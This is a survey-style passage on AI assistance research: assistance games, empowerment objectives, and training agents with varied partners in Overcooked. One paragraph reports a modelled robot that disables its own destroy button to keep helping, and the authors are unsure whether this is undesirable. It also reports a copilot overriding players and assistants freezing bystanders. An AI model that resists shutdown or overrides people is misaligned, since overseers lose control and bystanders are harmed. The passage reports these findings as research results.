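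Such reasoning could go on forever, with the person thinking about what the robot thinks about what the person thinks. Fisac and colleagues stop it by looking for a fixed point, a pair of habits that are each a sensible reply to the other. There may be several such pairs. If a person has a blue button and a red button, it seems natural for blue to mean "fetch the blue object", but the opposite code works just as well if both players use it. The players in an assistance game therefore still need a shared convention, and a robot with the wrong code will misread a person who is teaching clearly. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need the human ability to settle on the obvious choice.

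### A shape that the person cannot ask for

A literal robot may leave the person with no way to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a game that uses four building blocks. The person wants one of two upright shapes, which we can call wide and tall. The person puts down the first block and the robot puts the second on top of it, which suits either shape. The wide shape then needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct placement scores +1 and each wrong one scores −1.

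The person wants the wide shape, but the robot assigns it a probability b of only 0.25. The analysis has four levels of reasoning, each a reply to the one before.

**The lone expert** ignores the robot. An expert who wants the wide shape always puts the third block at the side. An expert who wants the tall shape finds the side and the top equally good, so picks each half the time.

**The naive robot** assumes it is watching a lone expert. When the person puts a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

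new belief in wide = (1 × b) ÷ (1 × b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b = 0.25, the formula 2b ÷ (1 + b) gives 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it completes it by putting the last block on top. If the person puts the third block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and completes it by adding a block at the side. The person gets the wrong shape in both cases. This happens whenever b is below one third, because the formula then gives less than one half. It cannot help to assume a more rational person, since the formula already assumes a perfectly rational one.

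**The pedagogic person** thinks about how the naive robot will reply. Here the naive robot has to be noisily rational, so that it sometimes picks the less promising option. With the robot's β at 1 and its belief in the wide shape at 0.4, it answers a side block with another side block about 40 percent of the time. It answers a top block with another top block about 12 percent of the time. The expected rewards are then:

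| The person wants | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

For someone who wants the tall shape, putting the block on top is now better than choosing at random, because it makes the robot surer of what to do.

**The pragmatic robot** assumes it is watching this pedagogic person, so it takes a block at the side to mean wide and a block on top to mean tall. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises from 0.25 to 1. If the person's β is 5, it rises to about 0.86, which is still more than enough for the robot to build the right shape.

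In this argument, the person prefers one signal over the other only because the imagined naive robot might make a mistake. If it never did, it would build the tall shape whatever the person did, and both columns of the table would be equal. For small b, the preference shrinks exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more reliable. A perfectly rational person would act on any difference, however small, but a real person might not notice it. The result is therefore more convincing as an account of which code the players should settle on than as a prediction that people will work it out.

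Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that four levels are enough for what they call action-separable games. In these games, each goal must have best teaching actions that no other goal shares, and teaching must not make the team do worse than one in which the robot knows the goal. The pragmatic robot and the pedagogic person then play the whole game as well as that fully informed team. Once the task has been solved with the goal known, finding their policies takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

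Many ordinary tasks lie outside this class. The office supplies example does because the person who teaches gives up 0.02. A kitchen with 30 dishes and ten possible first moves does too, because some dishes would have to share a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games with shared signals, where the robot would learn the goal over several steps, for later work. Within the class, the person can convey any goal, regardless of what the robot believed at first. They call the robot's strategy "maximally empowering", and the third view starts from this idea.

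### Learning a code over many rounds

So far both players have known the whole game and worked out their policies in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study players who have to learn by playing. In each of T rounds, the person sees a goal, which can differ from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and replies. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1.

They measure success against the best fixed code, meaning the best single rule for turning goals into the person's actions together with the best single rule for turning those actions into replies. The players' assistance regret is

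α × (total reward of the best fixed code, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward the players earned)

With α = 1, the players must match the best code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α at 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, where e is the base of natural logarithms. If the best code would earn 0.9 per round, the players aim for about 0.57.

Under a standard assumption, no efficient method can guarantee a better result than that target. Suppose the person has three buttons, and the assistant can perform 20 services, each of which satisfies some of the person's possible requests. A code assigns one service to each button, and the best code uses the three services that together satisfy the most requests. Finding those services is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than about 63 percent of the best answer is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing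 so would also give fast methods for a vast range of problems that seem to have none. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this result to learning over many rounds. They show that a fast learner with a better guarantee would imply RP = NP, meaning that fast algorithms using random choices could solve all of those problems, which most theorists doubt.

The 63 percent is achievable because the problem has diminishing returns. A new service adds less when existing ones already satisfy many of the requests. Known algorithms exploit this property, called submodularity. In the proposed method, the person uses past goals to compute a good code and follows their half of it. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of the person's actions and learns which reply brings the highest reward. The person should rarely change the code, because the assistant has to relearn its replies each time, and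 the assistant should adapt quickly when the code does change.

With this method the regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a way to express a whole set of replies as a string of actions, the person can announce a new code instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. The regret then grows as the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on the square root. At that rate, halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

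These guarantees hold only if the sequence of goals is fixed before play starts. The goals may change in any pattern, but not in response to what the players do. The guarantees can fail if an opponent picks each goal after studying the earlier rounds. Suppose there are three goals and two signals, and the players score 1 when the assistant names the goal. The person and the assistant choose their rules separately, so they cannot coordinate any random changes. For the assistant to be right about a goal more than half the time, some signal must make it name that goal with a probability above one half. Each signal can do this for only one goal, so at least one of the three goals is left over, and the opponent picks it. The players therefore average at most one half per round. In hindsight, a fixed code covering the two most frequent goals would have averaged at least two thirds, so the players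 stay at least one sixth per round behind, however long they play. With five goals and four signals, the same strategy keeps the players just below even the 63 percent target.

The guarantees do not cover goals that depend on what the assistant did last time. People's goals may well depend on that, even though no hostile opponent chooses them. The guarantees also assume that the assistant learns the exact reward after every round and that the person follows an elaborate algorithm. The work is strongest in showing what two well-designed programs can achieve and how much a shared code helps them.

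### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can misread someone who is doing the task without trying to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a path across some grass. The robot knows that the pavement is allowed and wants to learn whether the grass is too. If both are allowed, a person who isn't teaching may take either route, but a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a literal robot lowers its probability that the grass is allowed from one half to one third. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, which is a mistake if the person simply preferred the pavement.

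Milli and Dragan prove that this mismatch is at least as bad as the opposite one, in which a literal robot watches a teacher, in any game where the two players share their payoff. The proof has two steps. First, a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher does, because teaching is by definition an improvement with that robot. Second, a non-teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is by definition the best reply to a non-teacher.

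They also used data from 60 people who had moved through a small grid in which each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and earned a bonus for the learner's points. As expected, the literal robot guessed the dangerous colours better than the pragmatic robot when people were not teaching. It also did slightly better when they were teaching, although that difference was not statistically significant, whereas the pragmatic robot had done better in simulations with ideal teachers.

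One reason is that people who try to teach do not all teach the same way. The pedagogic model better described only 70 percent of them. But in simulation, a mixture of 70 percent teachers and 30 percent non-teachers lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy only to 90 percent, which would have kept it ahead. Real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a model that better predicted people's moves did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can get better at predicting actions while getting worse at inferring the goals behind them.

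Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, however accurate its model is, and so gives them more control over the outcome. The block game shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the person wants the wide shape a quarter of the time, as the robot believes. The naive robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the person teaches. The pragmatic robot is right every time with a teacher. With a non-teacher who wants the tall shape, it goes wrong whenever the third block lands at the side, so it is right only 62.5 percent of the time with non-teachers. On average, it does better than the naive robot if more than a third of people teach.

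The two robots also fail different people, which the average doesn't show. With the naive robot, people who want the wide shape never get it, whatever they do on their turn. With the pragmatic robot, the only people who get the wrong shape are those who want the tall one and put their block at the side. Once they have seen how the robot responds, they can avoid this by putting the block on top, without losing anything. The study could not show whether people do learn this, because its 60 participants gave demonstrations and never saw a robot react. Milli and Dragan suggest working on the human side instead, with robots simple enough for people to teach easily.

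## Third view: keep the person's options open

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their robot "maximally empowering" because the person can always get it to build the shape they want. The third view makes this kind of control the assistant's aim, instead of having it guess the person's goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues argue in *AvE* (2020) that guessing is fragile because the model of the human or the list of goals may be wrong. In one of their examples, a robot operates four doors in a building. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that they want door B and opens that one. A robot that opened both B and C would not need to infer the goal. It could leave A and D shut, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

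### Measuring options in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind of control in 2005 and called it empowerment:

empowerment of state s = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later state | s)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that a person's actions reveal about a later state. It equals the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, where the person's actions are the message sent and the later state is the message received.

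Suppose a person is in a hall with four doors to four different rooms and has to leave through one of them. If only one door is unlocked, the person ends up in the same room whatever they try, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If all four are unlocked and the person picks each equally often, there are log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the room. Knowing the choice removes all of it, so their empowerment is 2 bits. An assistant with the keys can raise it from 0 to 2 bits without guessing where the person wants to go.

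If two of the doors led to the same room, unlocking every door would give an empowerment of only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a moving floor carried the person to a random room whichever door they picked, they could still reach all four rooms, but the empowerment would be 0 because their choice wouldn't affect where they ended up.

### Blocks and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a small grid, where blocks too heavy for a simulated person to move hemmed them in. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. These are the results when the person started in the centre with a block on each side:

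| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps, when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

In the failures, the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the two were stuck. Goal inference was faster when the list of possible goals was short and correct, and empowerment was more reliable otherwise. The inference method was simple, though, and NOPA, which can undo unnecessary help, might have moved the block away.

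Exact empowerment takes too long to compute for an assistant that has to respond in real time. For a test with people, Du and colleagues estimated it roughly by trying ten random sequences of actions from the current position and measuring how widely the final positions spread. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot, which could not see the site, sometimes overrode the player's controls. Players landed 17 percent of the time with a copilot trained only on the game's reward, and 33 percent of the time with one that also earned a small bonus for a wider spread. The second copilot had learned to keep the craft steady. Players said it made parts of the task easier, but they did not report significantly more control. Both copilots were rewarded for landing in the right place, so the study supports adding empowerment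 to a task reward more than replacing the reward with it.

### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Random trials become a poor guide in more complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead measure what they call effective empowerment, the influence a person's actions have given how the person and the assistant actually behave. If the person in the hall uses only two doors, equally often, their effective empowerment is 1 bit, although the capacity is 2 bits.

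To estimate it, they train three neural networks, each of which produces a list of numbers called a representation:

- one represents the current state together with both players' actions;
- one represents the current state and the assistant's action, but leaves out the person's;
- one represents a later state.

Training makes each of the first two representations match later states that really followed, and not states taken from other moments. The strength of a match then shows how much more likely that later state is than usual. Subtracting the second network's match from the first's gives, up to a constant,

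log [probability of the later state, given both actions ÷ probability of the later state, given only the assistant's action]

In the hall with four open doors, knowing that the person chose door C raises the probability of room C from one quarter to one, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With only one door unlocked, knowing the choice doesn't change the probability, so the result is 0. The assistant uses this quantity as its reward at every step and learns by trial and error to maximise the total over time. It may therefore do something now that gives the person more influence later.

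Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this objective and what people want:

average reward of the person ≥ (e / β) × √(effective empowerment)

where β is again the person's rationality. The result needs an assistant that looks far enough ahead and a world in which every state can be reached. It also assumes that every way of spreading reward over the states is equally likely. This last assumption is hard to accept, because people rarely care equally about every arrangement of a room. The average is also taken over all those possible rewards, so the theorem promises nothing to a person with one particular goal. And since it gives only a minimum, more empowerment could go with less reward, as long as the reward stays above that minimum.

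In the experiments, the new method and AvE performed about equally well on a grid with two blocks. With more blocks, the new method did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by serving dishes. A program trained by imitation took the person's role.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
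|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but reward inference, the method it was compared with, never clearly beat random movement. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot nearby was almost full. It was following its partner's lead, which probably slowed the cooking.

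### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to coding assistants. Such an assistant often suggests a long block of code that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the user has to find and fix. Their method, Empower, trains a language model to write only the predictable part and then stop:

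1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely each following piece of the real text is, without seeing the problem that the program solves.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, and stop just before the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point.

Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4. Their product is about 0.90 after three pieces and 0.36 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer. The method needs only existing text, not user ratings.

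Predictability is connected to empowerment because a piece of text can't influence the rest of the program more than its own unpredictability allows. Writing predictable code therefore gives the programmer little control, and they lose little by letting the assistant write it. But unpredictable text doesn't always have much influence. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to anything, yet the assistant would still stop and wait for the programmer to choose it.

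Eighteen people worked on short Python problems for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the Empower assistant, trained with this method. The other was the same model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, without the training and limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the Empower assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it.

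The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less, but a simulated test on 554 competition problems suggests that Empower's suggestions were also more useful. Another language model, Gemma 3, played the programmer. It accepted similar shares of suggestions from Empower (67 percent) and from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens (65 percent), but 17.6 percent of the programs written with Empower passed all their tests, compared with 6.4 percent of those written with the untrained assistant.

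The method is meant for text written by human programmers, but in these experiments language models wrote the training programs. In the simulated tests, the assistant had trained on code by the same model it then helped. This familiarity can't explain the whole result, because assistants trained to write the next 10 or 20 tokens of the same programs scored no higher than about 7 percent. With a larger model as the programmer, Empower still came first with all three assistant models that Ellis and colleagues tried, but in one case it led by only 21.8 to 19.8 percent, which is within the margin of error.

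### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment counts every outcome a person can bring about, including the useless ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how this can go badly wrong. A person wants to reach one of four destinations within three steps. The assistant can either open the way to the destinations or activate a board of seven switches that do nothing useful, but not both.

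With the board, the person can flip any one of the seven switches or none at each of the three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the way open, the person can go to any of four destinations at any of three times, or stay put, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore activates the board and leaves every destination out of reach. Adding switches or steps can make this preference arbitrarily strong.

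Effective empowerment gets this case right. A person who cares only about the destinations never flips a switch, so their actions have no effect with the board and carry 2 bits with the way open. But effective empowerment has a similar flaw. Suppose someone rewires a control panel so that each button does what a different button used to do. The person's presses still determine the outcome as much as before, so the score stays the same, but they now get the wrong thing every time. In a two-button example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the person succeeds 90 percent of the time with one panel and never with the other, yet both panels score 0.9 bits. A real person might learn the new wiring, but an assistant guided by this score would have no reason to repair it.

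### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a score that ignores useless switches because it is built from goals:

power of a person = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals g, of C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would reach g if they tried, discounted for delay. The assistant considers every goal on the list but forms no belief about which one the person has. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a person who is certain to reach whichever of two goals they try for has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit, while a person with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

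The score also allows for people's mistakes. Suppose an assistant offers a noisily rational person a menu of k options, each serving a different goal. Adding options serves more goals but makes the person more likely to pick the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham show that the best k is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). For β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is six options, and the person picks the right one about 60 percent of the time and has roughly 1.1 bits of power. With 20 options, they would pick the right one 28 percent of the time and have about 0.65 bits. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would prefer the 20, because channel capacity is calculated as if people could use every option perfectly.

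The same reasoning supports asking for confirmation. In one model, a person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and doesn't much mind waiting. The best assistant waits for an order and one confirmation before acting, which raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. The assistant also benefits from making binding promises, such as labelling its buttons, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

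However, the score needs a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them, much as goal inference does. It has also had little testing. Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, training a robot in a small grid where a locked door kept the person out of part of the space. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Every open square counted as a possible goal, and such a list would be much harder to make for a house.

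### When a task needs a commitment

Many things people want involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to get in the way of that decision. Du and colleagues saw a small version of this problem in Lunar Lander. When they made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can go in more directions from the air than from the ground.

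Their answer was to keep the bonus small, and they suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. An assistant could act on its guess when the evidence is good and otherwise keep the person's options open. Heitzig and Potham describe a smoother combination, in which the assistant starts with all goals weighted equally and shifts the weights as it learns about the person. Their score already handles part of the problem, because landing is itself one of the possible goals, and an assistant that never let the person land would reduce C for that goal to zero. The assistant may delay an irreversible step to check for a mistake, but it has a reason to obey in the end.

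One irreversible step is an exception. In a simple model where the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, it usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently stop it from helping. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the robot disables the button only when it expects this to give people more power. Their argument depends on the robot correctly judging how useful it is.

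### People the assistant is not helping

An assistant that gives one person more options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. For each row of their results table, they used 100 random layouts and counted how often the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

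| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses, assistant raises the user's empowerment | Bystander loses, assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In other layouts it left the bystander boxed into a corner, because freeing them would not have helped the user. The 96 percent figure came from an assistant that kept freezing the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the empowerment assistant expected the bystander to move at random. Harm to bystanders is therefore a problem for the first view too, and a worse one in this test. The percentages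 count any loss, however small, so they don't show how serious the losses were.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had left the bystander worse off, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and the method doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

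Heitzig and Potham's objective does set such weights, and favours the people with the least power. It combines everyone's power as

total power = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × power of that person)

where a larger ξ means more aversion to inequality. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, the equivalent of one yes-or-no choice. With ξ = 1 the sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so the total is 0. If the assistant takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so the total falls below 0 however much power the other person gains. This protection weakens in a larger group. With ξ = 1, raising two other people from 1 bit to 10 bits each would be enough to justify taking the choice away. To protect it against gains by a thousand others, ξ would have to be about 10.

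## Fourth view: train with many different partners

In the first three views, the assistant works out the person's goal, the message in their actions, or how much they can still bring about. In the fourth, it relies on practice. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argue that the key to working well with people is a diverse set of training partners. An agent that has practised with enough kinds of partner should already have met one similar to the next. It then needs no list of goals or formula for human behaviour, because it has learned by trial and error how to respond to what a partner does.

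Researchers call the wider field ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of designing agents that can work with new teammates without arranging anything beforehand. Early methods often gave the agent a list of partner types and updated its beliefs about which type it was working with, much as the first view does with goals. In many later methods, a neural network learns during training which differences between partners matter.

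### Why self-play fails in cooperation

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at games such as Go. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why it works less well in cooperative games. In a contest, each player gains by exploiting the other's habits, so both keep meeting new situations. But once two cooperating partners have a habit that works, neither gains by trying another.

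Their example is a game for two players, red and blue, who start on opposite sides of a small grid with one green square above them and one below. Each step costs a point, but the players earn three points whenever they are standing on different green squares. There are two good conventions: red goes up and blue goes down, or the reverse. A pair that trains together settles on one of these and always matches. Suppose each pair picks its convention by chance, and we put the red player from one pair with the blue player from another. Then

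P(match) = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

With k equally good conventions, the chance falls to 1/k. In principle, blue could watch which way red goes and take the other square. But blue's training partner always went the same way, so blue never had to learn this.

The usual test for new methods is Overcooked, the cooking game in which Myers and colleagues tested empowerment. The two cooks move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both get the same reward for each delivery. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they can carry things clockwise or anticlockwise, but they get in each other's way if they don't choose the same direction. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents separately in each of the five standard kitchens and compared their scores in self-play and cross-play:

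| Kitchen | Partners who trained together | Partners who trained separately | Partners who trained separately from varied starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The last column shows that clashing conventions explain only part of the loss. For these results, agents began their practice games from positions that other pairings had reached, but each still practised only with its own copy. Most of the loss disappeared, so much of it must have come from unfamiliar positions, but some of the loss remained. In the ring, partners who trained together in the new way scored 269, which is 71 points more than partners who trained separately.

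Gessler and colleagues use a guessing game to show how an agent can fail with a new partner even when the two need no agreed code. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button lights an even-numbered bulb for one animal and an odd-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always tell which animal she saw. But a Bob who trained with one Alice has seen only the bulbs for her favourite button, and he fails with an Alice who prefers another.

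### A pool of partners

Strouse and colleagues call their remedy fictitious co-play. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random starting point. Save a copy of each one before training, when it reaches half of its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 copies, and train a final agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn from them at random.

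The 32 agents can differ in their conventions because each settled on them separately, and the three copies of each agent differ in skill. The partners no longer learn, so the final agent has to adapt to them. Its network also has a memory, so it can respond to what a partner did earlier in the game.

Practising with less skilled partners as well as fully trained ones greatly improved the final agent's results. With a program that imitated human play as its partner, the agent helped deliver 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when it had practised only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. In a study with 114 people, the agent from the full method also scored higher than its rivals, including one trained with an imitation of human players.

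Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners. Later methods choose partners more deliberately. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, includes one method that looks for partners who each require a different best response, and another that keeps creating partners to target the final agent's current weaknesses.

### Vary the kitchen instead

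A pool of partners does not help much if the kitchen changes. Agents trained with fictitious co-play scored zero in all 100 new kitchens in which Jha and colleagues tested them. An agent that practises in one kitchen can get by with a fixed sequence of moves, such as walking to the third square from the left and picking up whatever is there.

Their alternative, cross-environment cooperation, goes back to self-play but changes the kitchen from game to game. A generator takes the walls from one of the five standard kitchens, scatters pots, onions, dishes and delivery points around them, and makes sure that the cooks can still do the job. It can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The two methods average over different things:

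- fictitious co-play maximises the average score over partners, in one kitchen;
- cross-environment cooperation maximises the average score over kitchens, with a copy of the agent as the only partner.

Training in new kitchens can also prepare an agent for new partners. In the game with the green squares, a rule like "red goes up" is useless if the squares can be anywhere, so the agent has to learn something more general, such as heading for whichever square its partner leaves free. Jha and colleagues trained agents on random versions of this game, then tested them with new partners on the original version, which they had left out of training. The agents scored 0.931 out of 1. Perfect play would score 0.955, because the players need three steps to reach the squares.

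The method did less well when there were more ways to succeed. In a version that added two pink squares, the players could score by standing on opposite green squares or opposite pink ones. The method's score with new partners fell to 0.40, while fictitious co-play scored 0.25. In Overcooked, 80 people rated cross-environment agents the best partners, but they scored higher with agents trained with E3T, a method that trains in the test kitchen itself with a partly random partner.

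When Jha and colleagues varied both the kitchen and the partner, by adding E3T's noisy partners to their own method, the average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens dropped from 131 to 28. They suspected that so much variation required a larger network and longer training.

### Vary both

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) got the combination of varied partners and varied environments to work with a method they call Cross-Environment Co-Play. They count more than 700 papers that have used Overcooked to study coordination with new partners, almost all of which vary only the partner.

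In the first stage, they train several agents separately, each in self-play across a stream of generated kitchens, and save copies from early, middle and late in training. For Overcooked, the pool of saved copies contains three from each of six agents. In the second stage, they freeze the pool and train a final agent with random partners from it in random kitchens.

The final agent also has to predict what will happen next. Its network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, which we can call its memory, and uses this both to choose an action and to predict the next state. Training maximises

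average score over kitchens and partners − λ × prediction loss

where λ sets how much prediction counts, and

prediction loss = average of −log P(next state | memory, the agent's own action)

The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to what actually happens. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Suppose the partner is standing at a pot with an onion. To predict the next state well, the network must predict both that the partner will drop the onion and that the pot will then contain one more, so it has to learn about the partner and the kitchen together. Without the prediction loss, the agent did clearly worse in cross-play.

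Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a foraging game, in which two agents score only when both stand on the same one of two goal squares. Every method did well with familiar partners and squares. When the squares moved, ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play failed. Cross-environment cooperation handled the move but did worse with new partners, and when both the partner and the squares were new, it scored only about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play. Agents can therefore form clashing conventions even when they train in many places. It isn't clear why varied places were nearly enough in the green-square game but not in this one, since both games offer two equally good choices.

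Seventy-three people then played Overcooked with AI partners trained by six different methods. Each person played one 200-step game with a partner from each method, in random order, in one of two standard kitchens. Partners from the four single-kitchen methods had trained in the test kitchens, while those from the two cross-environment methods had not. Even so, people scored significantly higher with the Cross-Environment Co-Play partner than with any other. They also found it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

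This is a strong result for agents in unfamiliar kitchens, but E3T was not among the six methods. In Jha and colleagues' study, E3T scored higher with people than cross-environment cooperation did, so the two studies don't show which method would score highest in a kitchen where the agent can practise. The advantage doesn't seem to come from an unusually varied pool of partners. By Zhang and colleagues' measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, their pool was about as varied as the one for fictitious co-play and less varied than two of the others.

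### What the agent learns about its partner

An agent trained with fictitious co-play is not told to keep track of who its partner is. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) examined when agents start doing so on their own. Recurrent agents are neural networks with a memory that carries over from one step to the next. In the study's version of Overcooked, partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve soup. The agent could choose at any moment which of these jobs its partner did, and it earned a reward only for soup.

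A simple classifier could read the partner's speeds from the trained agent's memory, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agents also worked well with partners whose speeds they had not encountered in training, and could reassign the jobs when a different partner took over halfway through. When Mon-Williams and colleagues removed the agent's ability to assign jobs, its memory contained much less information about the partner, even less than the memory of an agent that had trained with only one partner.

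In another experiment, the agent could not see its partner. Its only inputs were its own position, its direction and what it was holding. The partners ranged from reliable to erratic. Agents trained with varied partners still averaged 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.1 for agents without a memory.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their agent. A classifier could predict from the agent's memory whether its partner came from early, middle or late in training, and the agent acted on the difference. Suppose the agent is carrying an onion, a nearby pot contains one onion and a pot further away contains two. The agent tends to use the nearby pot with a skilled partner, who will probably add the last onion, and the further pot with a weak partner, where it completes the soup itself.

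In both studies, the agent learned about the partner's ability. Zhang and colleagues note that their agent's memory captures broad skill but not what a particular partner intends to do. The results of Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest this is because an agent picks up the facts about its partner that help it earn more reward. If every partner in training wants the same soup, the agent gains nothing by learning to tell what a partner wants.

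### Language models that have to cooperate

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learning from text by a vast number of people has already prepared language models to work with every kind of partner. The study used 32 models and a simple maze. Two models each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on every move but could talk in any way they liked. For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone with both maps.

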